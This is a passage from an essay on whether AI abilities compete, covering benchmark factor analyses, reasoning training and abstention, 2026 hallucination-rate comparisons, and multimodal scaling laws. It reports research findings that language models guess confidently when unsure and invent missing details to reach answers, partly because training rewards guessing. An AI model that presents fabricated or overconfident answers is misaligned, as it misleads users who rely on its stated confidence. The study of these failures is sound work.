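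average correlation between remainders ≈ −1 ÷ (K − 1)

For five tests this is −0.25, almost exactly the average Krakauer found. That average would have been about the same whether the abilities competed, helped each other or had no effect on each other.

Differences between the pairs are more informative than the average. After the subtraction, the correlation was still 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school mathematics and programming, but it was −0.80 between school mathematics and graduate-level science. Models therefore seem to differ in their mix of strengths as well as in overall quality.

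A separate analysis by Krakauer is a better test of whether one of these abilities comes at the expense of another. He removed only the trend over time, so that each model's score showed how far it was ahead of or behind what its release date would predict. All ten correlations were then positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation. The weakest correlation, between school mathematics and graduate-level science, was 0.47, so models that were unusually good at one for their date tended to be good at the other too.

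### Newer models and larger models

Removing the trend over time matters because overall ability is closely tied to release date. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. A rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch gives the example of a benchmark with results ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). That range alone is enough to produce high correlations with other benchmarks.

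Zhu tested how much of the general factor comes from newer models scoring higher by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing the distances from the line. The first factor's share of the common variation, measured with three factors, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true change could have been anything from a small rise to a drop of 33 percentage points. When Zhu counted each model only once instead of at several reasoning settings, the share fell from about 90% to 66%. With the time trend removed, still only one factor passed the comparison with random data.

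Controlling for release date also removes real progress, because later models tend to have better data, better methods and larger budgets. It doesn't remove differences in funding between developers that release models in the same month. Those differences could keep the correlations positive even if abilities competed within every model, because a larger budget can improve all of them at once.

Zhu could adjust for training compute in only 58 models, because developers often keep it secret. In this group, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, but oddly, adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because newer models are also larger, but with so few models the difference could also be chance.

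Size is easier to study in open models, whose parameter counts are public. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 of them on 19 sets of multiple-choice problems, which covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowered it to 0.48 and made a few of the correlations slightly negative. The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of the resources used to train a model, since two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text.

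Kearns also found a general factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. It split into two large factors, explaining 41% and 36%, in a statistical model that took size into account. That model also rescaled the scores, and rescaling alone produced nearly the same split, so the result doesn't show that size had been hiding two distinct abilities. The new scale stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. If we ignore the correction for lucky guesses, a rise from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%. The number of abilities a study finds can therefore depend on how it scales the scores.

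Making a model larger also helps some abilities more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) separates the effect of a model's size from that of its release date, and finds that small models still do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge, even after good post-training. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates four underlying skills and finds that they improve at different rates as models grow. Two developers with equal budgets could therefore produce models with different strengths if one built a larger model and the other trained a smaller one for longer.

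Some strong correlations between tests nearly disappear after adjusting for general ability. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) introduces a test whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with Balrog, a set of video games, and 0.80 with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. When the Epoch index, used as the measure of general ability, was held fixed, these correlations fell to 0.07 and 0.30. However, the Balrog comparison covers only 13 models, and Epoch's data include both Balrog and WeirdML, so the adjustment also removes part of the relationship it was meant to isolate. The same problem affects any study that uses a general score in place of a developer's actual resources.

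### What the benchmarks leave out

Scores on different benchmarks can rise together because the benchmarks are similar. For example, Zhu's twelve benchmarks include two versions of the same test of working in a computer terminal. Across Epoch's benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. This small gap could mean that one ability contributes to performance in all the categories, or that most of the tests measure much the same thing.

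*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses 56 benchmarks and 53 models to examine construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Some of the benchmarks test for bias against particular groups of people. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by at least 0.66 among both older and newer models. The test's format apparently mattered more than its subject. The paper also warns that several benchmarks use the same AI model to grade answers, so quirks in its grading could make their scores rise and fall together.

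Saturation, by contrast, lowers the correlations between benchmarks. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly due to luck and errors in the answer key. A benchmark may therefore look independent of the others only because it is too easy.

The most serious gap in this evidence is that none of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests vision, learning after release, or control of a robot. The leaderboard had a vision benchmark, but including it would have cut the sample by about a third because too few models had been tested on it. One of the twelve subtracts points for wrong answers, which is somewhat related to metacognition. A general factor drawn from these benchmarks can't show how the untested abilities relate to the rest.

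Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, which measured abstract reasoning, keeping track of objects, and adapting to a change in the rules. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but for the picture version of the abstract reasoning test, the correlation was only 0.09. Because at most ten models took that version, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result is a reason to test vision more widely, but it is not yet evidence that visual ability is separate from the others.

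A deeper objection from the ADeLe Team, which is developing a rival method, is that factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If nearly all of them have the ability, or nearly all lack it, no factor for it will appear. In a sample of models like GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, lasting memory would not appear as a factor, however much it mattered. The models also change every few months, while human populations are much more stable, which may explain why one study of models finds three factors and another finds one.

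The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, including metacognition, and rates how much of each a task demands. Its method can then estimate one model's profile without comparing it with other models. But someone still had to choose the abilities, and tasks that demand a lot of one ability often demand a lot of another.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged profiles, though the team also considers these two claims inconsistent. If three systems score 90, 80 and 70 on science and 30, 20 and 10 on vision, the correlation between the two abilities is 1 and one factor explains all the differences between the systems. Yet each system scores 60 points higher on science than on vision. A general factor describes how systems differ from each other, whereas jaggedness describes how a single system's abilities compare with people's. The leading models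 could therefore all have the same weakness even if their scores were perfectly correlated across abilities.

### A comparison that could reveal a trade-off

A useful comparison would involve models that came out at about the same time and used the same training compute and test-time compute, but whose developers divided the training resources differently. Models that have a larger training budget or reason for longer may do better on many tests at once, which would hide a trade-off. If the models that were better at one ability were consistently worse at another, this would be some evidence that the two abilities compete.

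There may be too few suitable models to detect a modest trade-off. Researchers would need about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3. Zhu had compute figures for 58 models, which differed in date and budget, and could adjust for those differences only statistically.

Released models can also be misleading in the other direction. Kearns points out that companies may publish only the models that did well in internal tests. Suppose a company trains four models: one is good at both maths and coding, one only at maths, one only at coding, and one at neither. Across all four, the two abilities are uncorrelated. If the company releases all but the last, the correlation among the released models is −0.5, and anyone who saw only those models might wrongly conclude that maths and coding compete.

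An experiment by a single developer would avoid most of these problems. The developer could train a series of models of the same size with the same amount of computation, give between 10% and 90% of the training to one ability and the rest to another, and publish every result. Each mixture would need several training runs, because identical settings can produce slightly different scores. The tests would have to be hard enough that no model came near full marks. If the second ability got worse as its share of the training shrank, the cause could be interference from the first ability or just a lack of practice. To find out which, the developer could compare each model with one that had the same amount of practice in the second ability and none in the first.

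Longpre and colleagues did something similar with languages, where text is plentiful and scoring is easy. It would be harder with metacognition or robot control because good tests for them are scarce. Most developers could also only afford to run such a series on small models, where interference is probably worse.

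## Does better reasoning come at the cost of knowing one's own limits?

Metacognition is one of the few abilities that researchers have studied in something close to a controlled comparison, testing models before and after training in reasoning. The training made the models more accurate but worse at declining questions that have no answer. The most likely cause of this apparent trade-off between reasoning and metacognition is what developers reward during training, which they can change.

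### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. To test a language model, researchers ask it to state its confidence in each answer, group the answers by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap across groups is the calibration error.

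Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who knew only that it rains on 30% of days could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property psychologists call sensitivity.

Abstention means declining to answer, either because the model doesn't know or because the question has no answer. Suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model declines 30 questions, 24 of them unanswerable. Its recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declined, is 24 ÷ 40 = 60%. Its precision, the share of declined questions that were unanswerable, is 24 ÷ 30 = 80%. Researchers need both figures, since a model that declined everything would have perfect recall.

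### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on a set of questions that includes more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The team also made standard maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention. Its judgements matched human labels about 88% of the time in a sample.

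To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in maths and science, the subjects in which they had been trained to reason. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and used it to reach an answer.

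More test-time compute didn't improve abstention. When the team let the model s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Size also made almost no difference, since the Llama models abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Abstention is therefore an exception to the usual pattern of larger models doing better at nearly everything.

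The cause is easier to locate in the Tülu 3 models because their developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example responses and then on people's preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, and abstention got worse.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models were also trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning rather than with rewards, so the Tülu result is more direct evidence about the effect of rewards. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

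The team also recovered some of the loss with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that described when a model should not answer. Both kinds of model then abstained more often without losing much precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if instructions can improve a model's behaviour, the model probably already had some of the ability and wasn't using it.

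### What models can detect about themselves

The models' chains of reasoning support this interpretation. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubt expressed in the chains even when the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the difference.

Noticing a flawed problem differs somewhat from monitoring one's own thinking, because the flaw is in the problem. A person can spot a missing number in a recipe without any insight into her own mind. A more direct test of self-monitoring is whether a model can report something that is true only of its internal state.

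In October 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published a test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced inside a model. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

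A success rate of 20% is too low to rely on, and detecting an artificial signal is different from knowing whether an answer is right. However, the most capable models Lindsey tested did best. We would expect the opposite if reasoning ability and self-monitoring competed, although the models also differed in many other ways.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models may answer questions when they are uncertain because their training and tests reward guessing. A "hallucination" is a plausible false statement by a language model.

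Some of these errors begin in pretraining. Many facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn, so it can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Their reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many were never seen.

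A model can make these errors and still be well calibrated. If it gives each of five dates a 20% chance and has to name one, it will be wrong four times out of five, as its probabilities imply. To avoid false answers, it must also be able to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a very simple system could avoid them completely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. So not every system has to make such errors, but this one would be of little use.

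Post-training could teach a model to decline, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. If an error costs c points, the expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

expected score = p − (1 − p) × c

Declining scores zero, so a model should answer only if this is positive:

| Chance of being right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
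|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A guess made with 20% confidence gains an average of 0.2 points if errors carry no penalty, but loses an average of 2.2 if each error deducts 3 points. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets eight of them right. On an ordinary test, which doesn't penalize errors, the second model wins by 68 to 60. If each error deducts 3 points, its 32 errors lower its score to −28.

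Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They don't think adding a few hallucination tests will solve the problem while the best-known benchmarks continue to reward guessing. Instead, they propose stating in each question that the model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and that an error loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. Answering then raises the model's expected score exactly when its confidence is above t. For a threshold of 75%, this formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

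Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. A list of possible cat names can include some bad ones, while a drug dose should be right. If the threshold is hidden, no imperfect model is best for every use, because a model that suits one will be too cautious or not cautious enough for another. If the threshold is stated, a model that can estimate its own confidence can adapt to it, so the same model can be best at every threshold.

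The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not that the tests caused any particular model to guess. Benchmarks influence training only through developers' decisions about what to reward. The decline in abstention during the last stage of Tülu's training is closer to direct evidence. So is OpenAI's finding, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and much less so afterward.

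### Paying for honest confidence

If the reward is the cause, changing it should reduce the conflict. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this by having a model reason, answer, and then state its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1. The reward was

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

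Suppose the model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages −0.6. If it states 20%, its reward is 0.36 when right and −0.04 when wrong, which averages 0.04, the highest average possible for that answer. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under this reward, accurate answers and honest confidence therefore don't conflict.

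Both parts of the reward are necessary. A model rewarded only on its Brier score could give an obviously wrong answer, state zero confidence, and get a perfect score. Rewarding only correctness would not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

Damani and colleagues found that their method greatly improved calibration without a meaningful loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions absent from training. Training that rewarded only correctness made calibration worse. This is good evidence that the training target, one of the four sources of trade-offs, caused much of the conflict. However, the experiment used a small model and questions with known answers. A model that learns to say it is 20% sure of a birthday may still not notice when a question leaves out necessary information, such as the dog's weight.

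### How often the models of 2026 guess

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Each question has an answer, so unlike AbstentionBench it tests whether a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as

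wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. It includes errors the model was confident about as well as guesses.

In autumn 2026, the rates Artificial Analysis reported ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%.

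The benchmark's net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Together with the rate, it reveals how each model divided its responses. If A is the percentage of right answers and r is the rate as a fraction, then

net score = A − r × (100 − A)

For Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%, A is about 65. Claude Fable 5.1's rate follows from its 68% accuracy and its net score of 46:

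| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | about 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

The models with more right answers also have higher hallucination rates, which looks like a trade-off between knowledge and restraint. Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%, fits this pattern. It isn't among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, and at that hallucination rate it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

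Some of this pattern is automatic, though, because guessing produces some right answers. If Carbon had guessed on the 37% of questions it didn't fully answer and got about 18% of them right, it would have matched Opus's accuracy. The difference in accuracy may therefore come partly or entirely from willingness to guess. A low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Carbon's high net score is better evidence, because it reflects many right answers and few wrong ones.

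Comparing different companies' models can disprove the claim that strong general ability always comes with frequent guessing. The claim seemed plausible when The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* appeared earlier in 2026. Grok had the lowest hallucination rate on record, about 22%, but scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with the leaders' 57. Carbon led a later version of the index with 59 points, followed by Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). These three models had almost equal general ability, but their hallucination rates were 11%, 50% and about 51%.

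Such a comparison can't show what Opus 5.5 would lose if Anthropic trained it to guess less, since the companies' resources and methods differ. Google may also have given up something the index doesn't measure to make its models guess less. Comparing successive models from the same company is more informative, although companies change many things between versions.

In two of these comparisons, guessing fell sharply with little or no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy fell only from 56% to 55%, according to Artificial Analysis, so the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by about 17 percentage points. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% for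 GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October, so OpenAI's next figure, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, is not directly comparable with the earlier one. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model guesses more.

OpenAI also published its own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra and changed it from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). A hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions and on what the testers divide by. If a model answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and got the other two wrong, its error rate across all questions would be 2%, but its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition would be 100%.

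GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% about a year after OpenAI researchers helped write the paper on why models guess, so understanding the incentive to guess evidently did not remove it straight away. Even so, the field has improved since Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, when all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

### A limit that better training can't remove

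Some conflict would remain even with a perfect reward. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- accuracy: the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline
- trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate
- human-level reasoning: whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution, the system has some chance of solving it too

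Panigrahy and Sharan's main proof is about deciding whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. Let A be an AI system that examines programs and replies "always finishes", "doesn't always finish" or "don't know". They construct a program, G, whose input is another program, P, and a step-by-step record of A examining P. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always finishes. If so, G runs P on the same input that G received and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

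If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only after A has certified that P finishes. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that G is safe to run. But if A certified G, someone could give G its own code and the record of that certification. G would then have to run itself on that same input and return a result different from its own, which is impossible, so it would never finish and A's certificate would be false. An accurate A therefore can't certify G, and has to reply "don't know" to a question that its users can answer.

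Developers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but Panigrahy and Sharan could then construct a new G from that version. They also prove a similar result for calibrated systems, whose stated probabilities can be off by up to 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes running, there is a program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, but the system always abstains on it. In another version of the result, for any number of steps, however large, there is a question that a person can settle with a short proof but that takes the system almost that many steps to answer.

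The definitions are much stricter than those used for real systems. One mistake in a billion answers makes a system inaccurate, and one problem that a person can solve but the system can't makes it less than human-level. Under the usual definitions of AGI, a system could fail on G and still qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system subject to their theorem could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

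The new theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines, a conclusion the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew from Kurt Gödel's related theorem about mathematical proof. A standard objection to their argument is that people can't be certain of their own soundness either. In the new theorem, the users' advantage comes from assuming something about A that A can't safely assume about itself. If the users are wrong to trust A, their proof fails.

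The theorem shows that a system that never makes a mistake has to decline some questions it could otherwise have answered. But the known examples are puzzles built from the system's own code. The theorem gives no reason to expect that training a model to reason better about medicine will make it guess more about birthdays.

### When self-monitoring saves effort

Metacognition may even make reasoning cheaper. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, argue that AI systems should monitor their own uncertainty and use it to decide how much computation each problem deserves. People do this when they skim an easy page and reread a hard one. The paper describes a controller that chooses between ways of handling a problem, and proposes minimising

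average of (error + α × cost of the chosen method) + β × cost of the controller

where α and β determine how much computing costs matter compared with errors.

The controller uses resources too, so it has to save more than it uses. Suppose a system has a quick method that uses 1 unit per problem and solves only easy problems, and a slow one that uses 10 units and solves everything. On 100 problems, always using the slow method takes 1,000 units. If 80 of the problems are easy and a perfect controller uses half a unit per problem, the total is 80 + 200 + 50 = 330 units. If only five are easy, the total is 5 + 950 + 50 = 1,005 units, which is more than using the slow method every time without a controller.

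The savings also depend on calibration. If the controller is overconfident and sends ten of the hard problems to the quick method, the system gets them wrong. An underconfident controller wastes computation on easy problems, and longer reasoning can sometimes lower accuracy.

One objection is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so developers can use more of it. Chuprov and colleagues reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make a system more robust at any scale, and that using less computation makes AI cheaper, more widely available and less damaging to the environment. AbstentionBench gives their first point some support, because neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably improved abstention.

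Another objection is that a system can generate several answers and check them afterwards. This can work well, but it uses computation on every candidate, including the bad ones, and may be too slow when a robot or a car has to act immediately. Chuprov and colleagues would prefer the system to judge in advance where extra effort is likely to help. They accept that developers already use some similar methods under other names, but think the field lacks a common theory of when these methods are worth using.

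Their own experiment is only weak evidence about language models, because it tested federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model without sharing their data. Twenty simulated participants trained a model to classify retinal scans, and four of them used deliberately wrong labels. The server compared the participants' updates and tried to exclude the bad ones. The model learned faster and more accurately with some exclusion methods than with others. Calling this metacognition is a stretch, since the server was checking other computers' contributions, not the limits of its own knowledge.

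Detecting an error also helps only if the system can then do something better. Chuprov and colleagues cite theoretical work on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in which accurately detecting errors can lower overall performance if the replacement labels aren't good enough. A language model has more options, since it can reason for longer, look something up, ask the user for the dog's weight or decline to answer.

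## Does learning to see and act weaken language and reasoning?

A model that learns from images or robot movements usually stores what it learns in the same parameters it uses for language. Learning to see and act might therefore compete with language and reasoning, or help them by teaching the model things that people rarely write down. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, adding images did little harm to language as long as training still included plenty of text. Training on robot movements can do much more damage, although researchers have found several ways to limit it.

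### How much of the physical world is in text

Yann LeCun, who also argues that AI should specialise, thinks that a language model can't get a good model of the physical world from text. Part of his argument is about quantity. In talks, he has estimated that a person's optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has then received

2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 115 trillion bytes

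through her eyes, which is roughly as much data as the whole training text of a large language model.

LeCun also objects to the way language models learn. They predict the exact next token, but nobody could predict every pixel of a video, because that would require knowing, for example, where each leaf will be on a windy day. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns its input into a more abstract description and predicts only that. According to Transformer, the goal is a world model that an agent could use to simulate the results of an action before taking it. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, is working on this.

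The usual reply is that language and images already carry much of this knowledge. Counting bytes overstates how much a child learns by looking, because one moment looks almost the same as the next, and JEPA itself depends on discarding most of the detail. Text is more condensed because its writers have picked out what matters. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained on text. LeCun's own V-JEPA 2 needed very little robot footage, which also suggests that learning by watching can replace much of learning by doing.

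An article in Transformer compares its writer's 50 hours of driving practice with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. The comparison counts against language models, which have been trained on driving manuals but still can't drive. It also counts against the idea that grounding in seeing and acting is enough, because Waymo's system has had far more of that practice than any person and its cars still sometimes drive in circles.

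However, people write about latitude much more than about the feel of a full coffee cup. Text probably describes some parts of the physical world and leaves out others. Researchers can find out which by training similar models with and without images and comparing them.

### A formula for competition and synergy

Researchers who study mixed training usually measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts data it hasn't seen. Lower is better. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and data sets grow, and a formula for this is called a scaling law. A common one is

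loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data in tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers estimate it and the other four constants from experiments. The same formula works for pictures and sound once software has converted them into tokens.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended the formula to a model that trains on two kinds of data, i and j:

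joint loss = ½ × (loss on i alone + loss on j alone) − C + A′ ÷ N^α′ + B′ ÷ (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β′

The calculation starts with the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. It then subtracts C, the most that training on both kinds can reduce the loss, and adds two penalties, one for having too few parameters to learn both and one for having too little data. The two kinds of data compete if the penalties add up to more than C. If the total is less than C, there is synergy, meaning that a single model trained on both has a lower loss than the average of the separate models.

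Suppose C is 0.10. A small model with penalties of 0.12 and 0.06 has a loss 0.08 higher than the average loss of the separate models. In a larger model with more data, the penalties might shrink to 0.05 and 0.03, which would put the joint loss 0.02 below that average. The "competition barrier" is the point where the penalties add up to C.

The team fitted the formula to pairs of data types, such as code and text, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model with about 28 billion parameters, trained on about 45 billion tokens. The team then trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, text, or both. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on both, with 50 billion tokens, crossed the barrier as predicted.

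This was a demanding test, because the model was more than four times as large as any the team had used to fit the formula. But speech and text are a favourable pair, since speech is mostly spoken language, and the team didn't run the same test with pictures. The formula also guarantees synergy at a large enough scale whenever C is above zero, because C stays fixed while the penalties shrink. And because the joint loss is an average, a large gain in speech could hide a small decline in text.

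The team did see signs of competition during training. One model with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving at speech for about 15,000 steps, even though its average performance across speech and text kept improving. These stalls were less common in larger models, which probably had enough capacity to learn both kinds of data at once.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) predicts the opposite, that interference grows with scale because vision improves more slowly than language. Aghajanyan and colleagues did find that images benefited less than text from added parameters, with an α of 0.13 compared with 0.18. But a study from October 2026 found an α of 0.50 for images and 0.34 for text. These figures depend on the data and on how the software converts images into tokens, so they are weak evidence of what much larger models will do.

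### What happens to text when images join the training data

That study is by Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, who ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Other data can use up a model's capacity, and it can also make each token of the original data less useful. For the second kind of harm, they estimate

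effective data = actual data × e^(v × share of the other data in the mix)

where a negative v means interference:

| Added data | v for text | v for images | v for audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | no clear effect | no clear effect | – |

If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, the model learns text as if it had trained on roughly 5% less of it. With equal amounts of image and text tokens, the reduction would be about 24%. Images and text therefore interfere with each other, but the effect on text is small when text makes up most of the mix.

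Capacity matters less for text than for images or audio. When text makes up a tenth of the data mix, the model behaves as though 66% of its parameters were available for text. At the same share, the figure is 47% for images and 19% for audio. In the formula, this penalty shrinks as the model grows.

The interference also depends on whether the model is understanding images or generating them. When Khandelwal and colleagues analysed the two tasks separately, text data helped the model describe images but hurt its ability to generate them. An AGI needs to understand images, but it is much less clear whether it needs to generate them. The team didn't separately analyse how each image task affects text, so the harm that images do to text might not come mainly from generation.

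In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) had already trained 457 models on images and text from the start. With ten times as much compute, the models' loss fell by about 10.7%, almost the same as the 10.5% implied by the figures for GPT-3, which learned only from text. They also compared early fusion, in which one network handles words and pieces of images together, with late fusion, in which a separate vision network processes the images first. The two performed about equally well, though early fusion was slightly better in small models. These results show that mixed models improve with compute at about the same rate as a text-only model, but not whether learning from images makes them worse at language by a fixed amount.

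Measuring any loss in language or reasoning requires a text-only model for comparison. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compares a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on that text plus 520 billion tokens of other data, such as video and captioned images. The mixed models predicted ordinary web text about as well as the text-only model, and the one trained with plain video did slightly better. All the mixed models were somewhat worse on a collection of less familiar text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) fixed the text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed at any of six model sizes.

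The two experiments are good evidence against serious interference, but they gave the mixed models extra training. A developer with a fixed budget would have to cut text to make room for images. Cutting the text from 250 billion tokens to 192 billion would leave room for 58 billion image tokens, or 30% of the remaining text. Using the text exponent from Khandelwal and colleagues, that cut would raise the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text by about 9%. Text and images therefore compete for the budget to some extent, even if training on images does no harm in itself.

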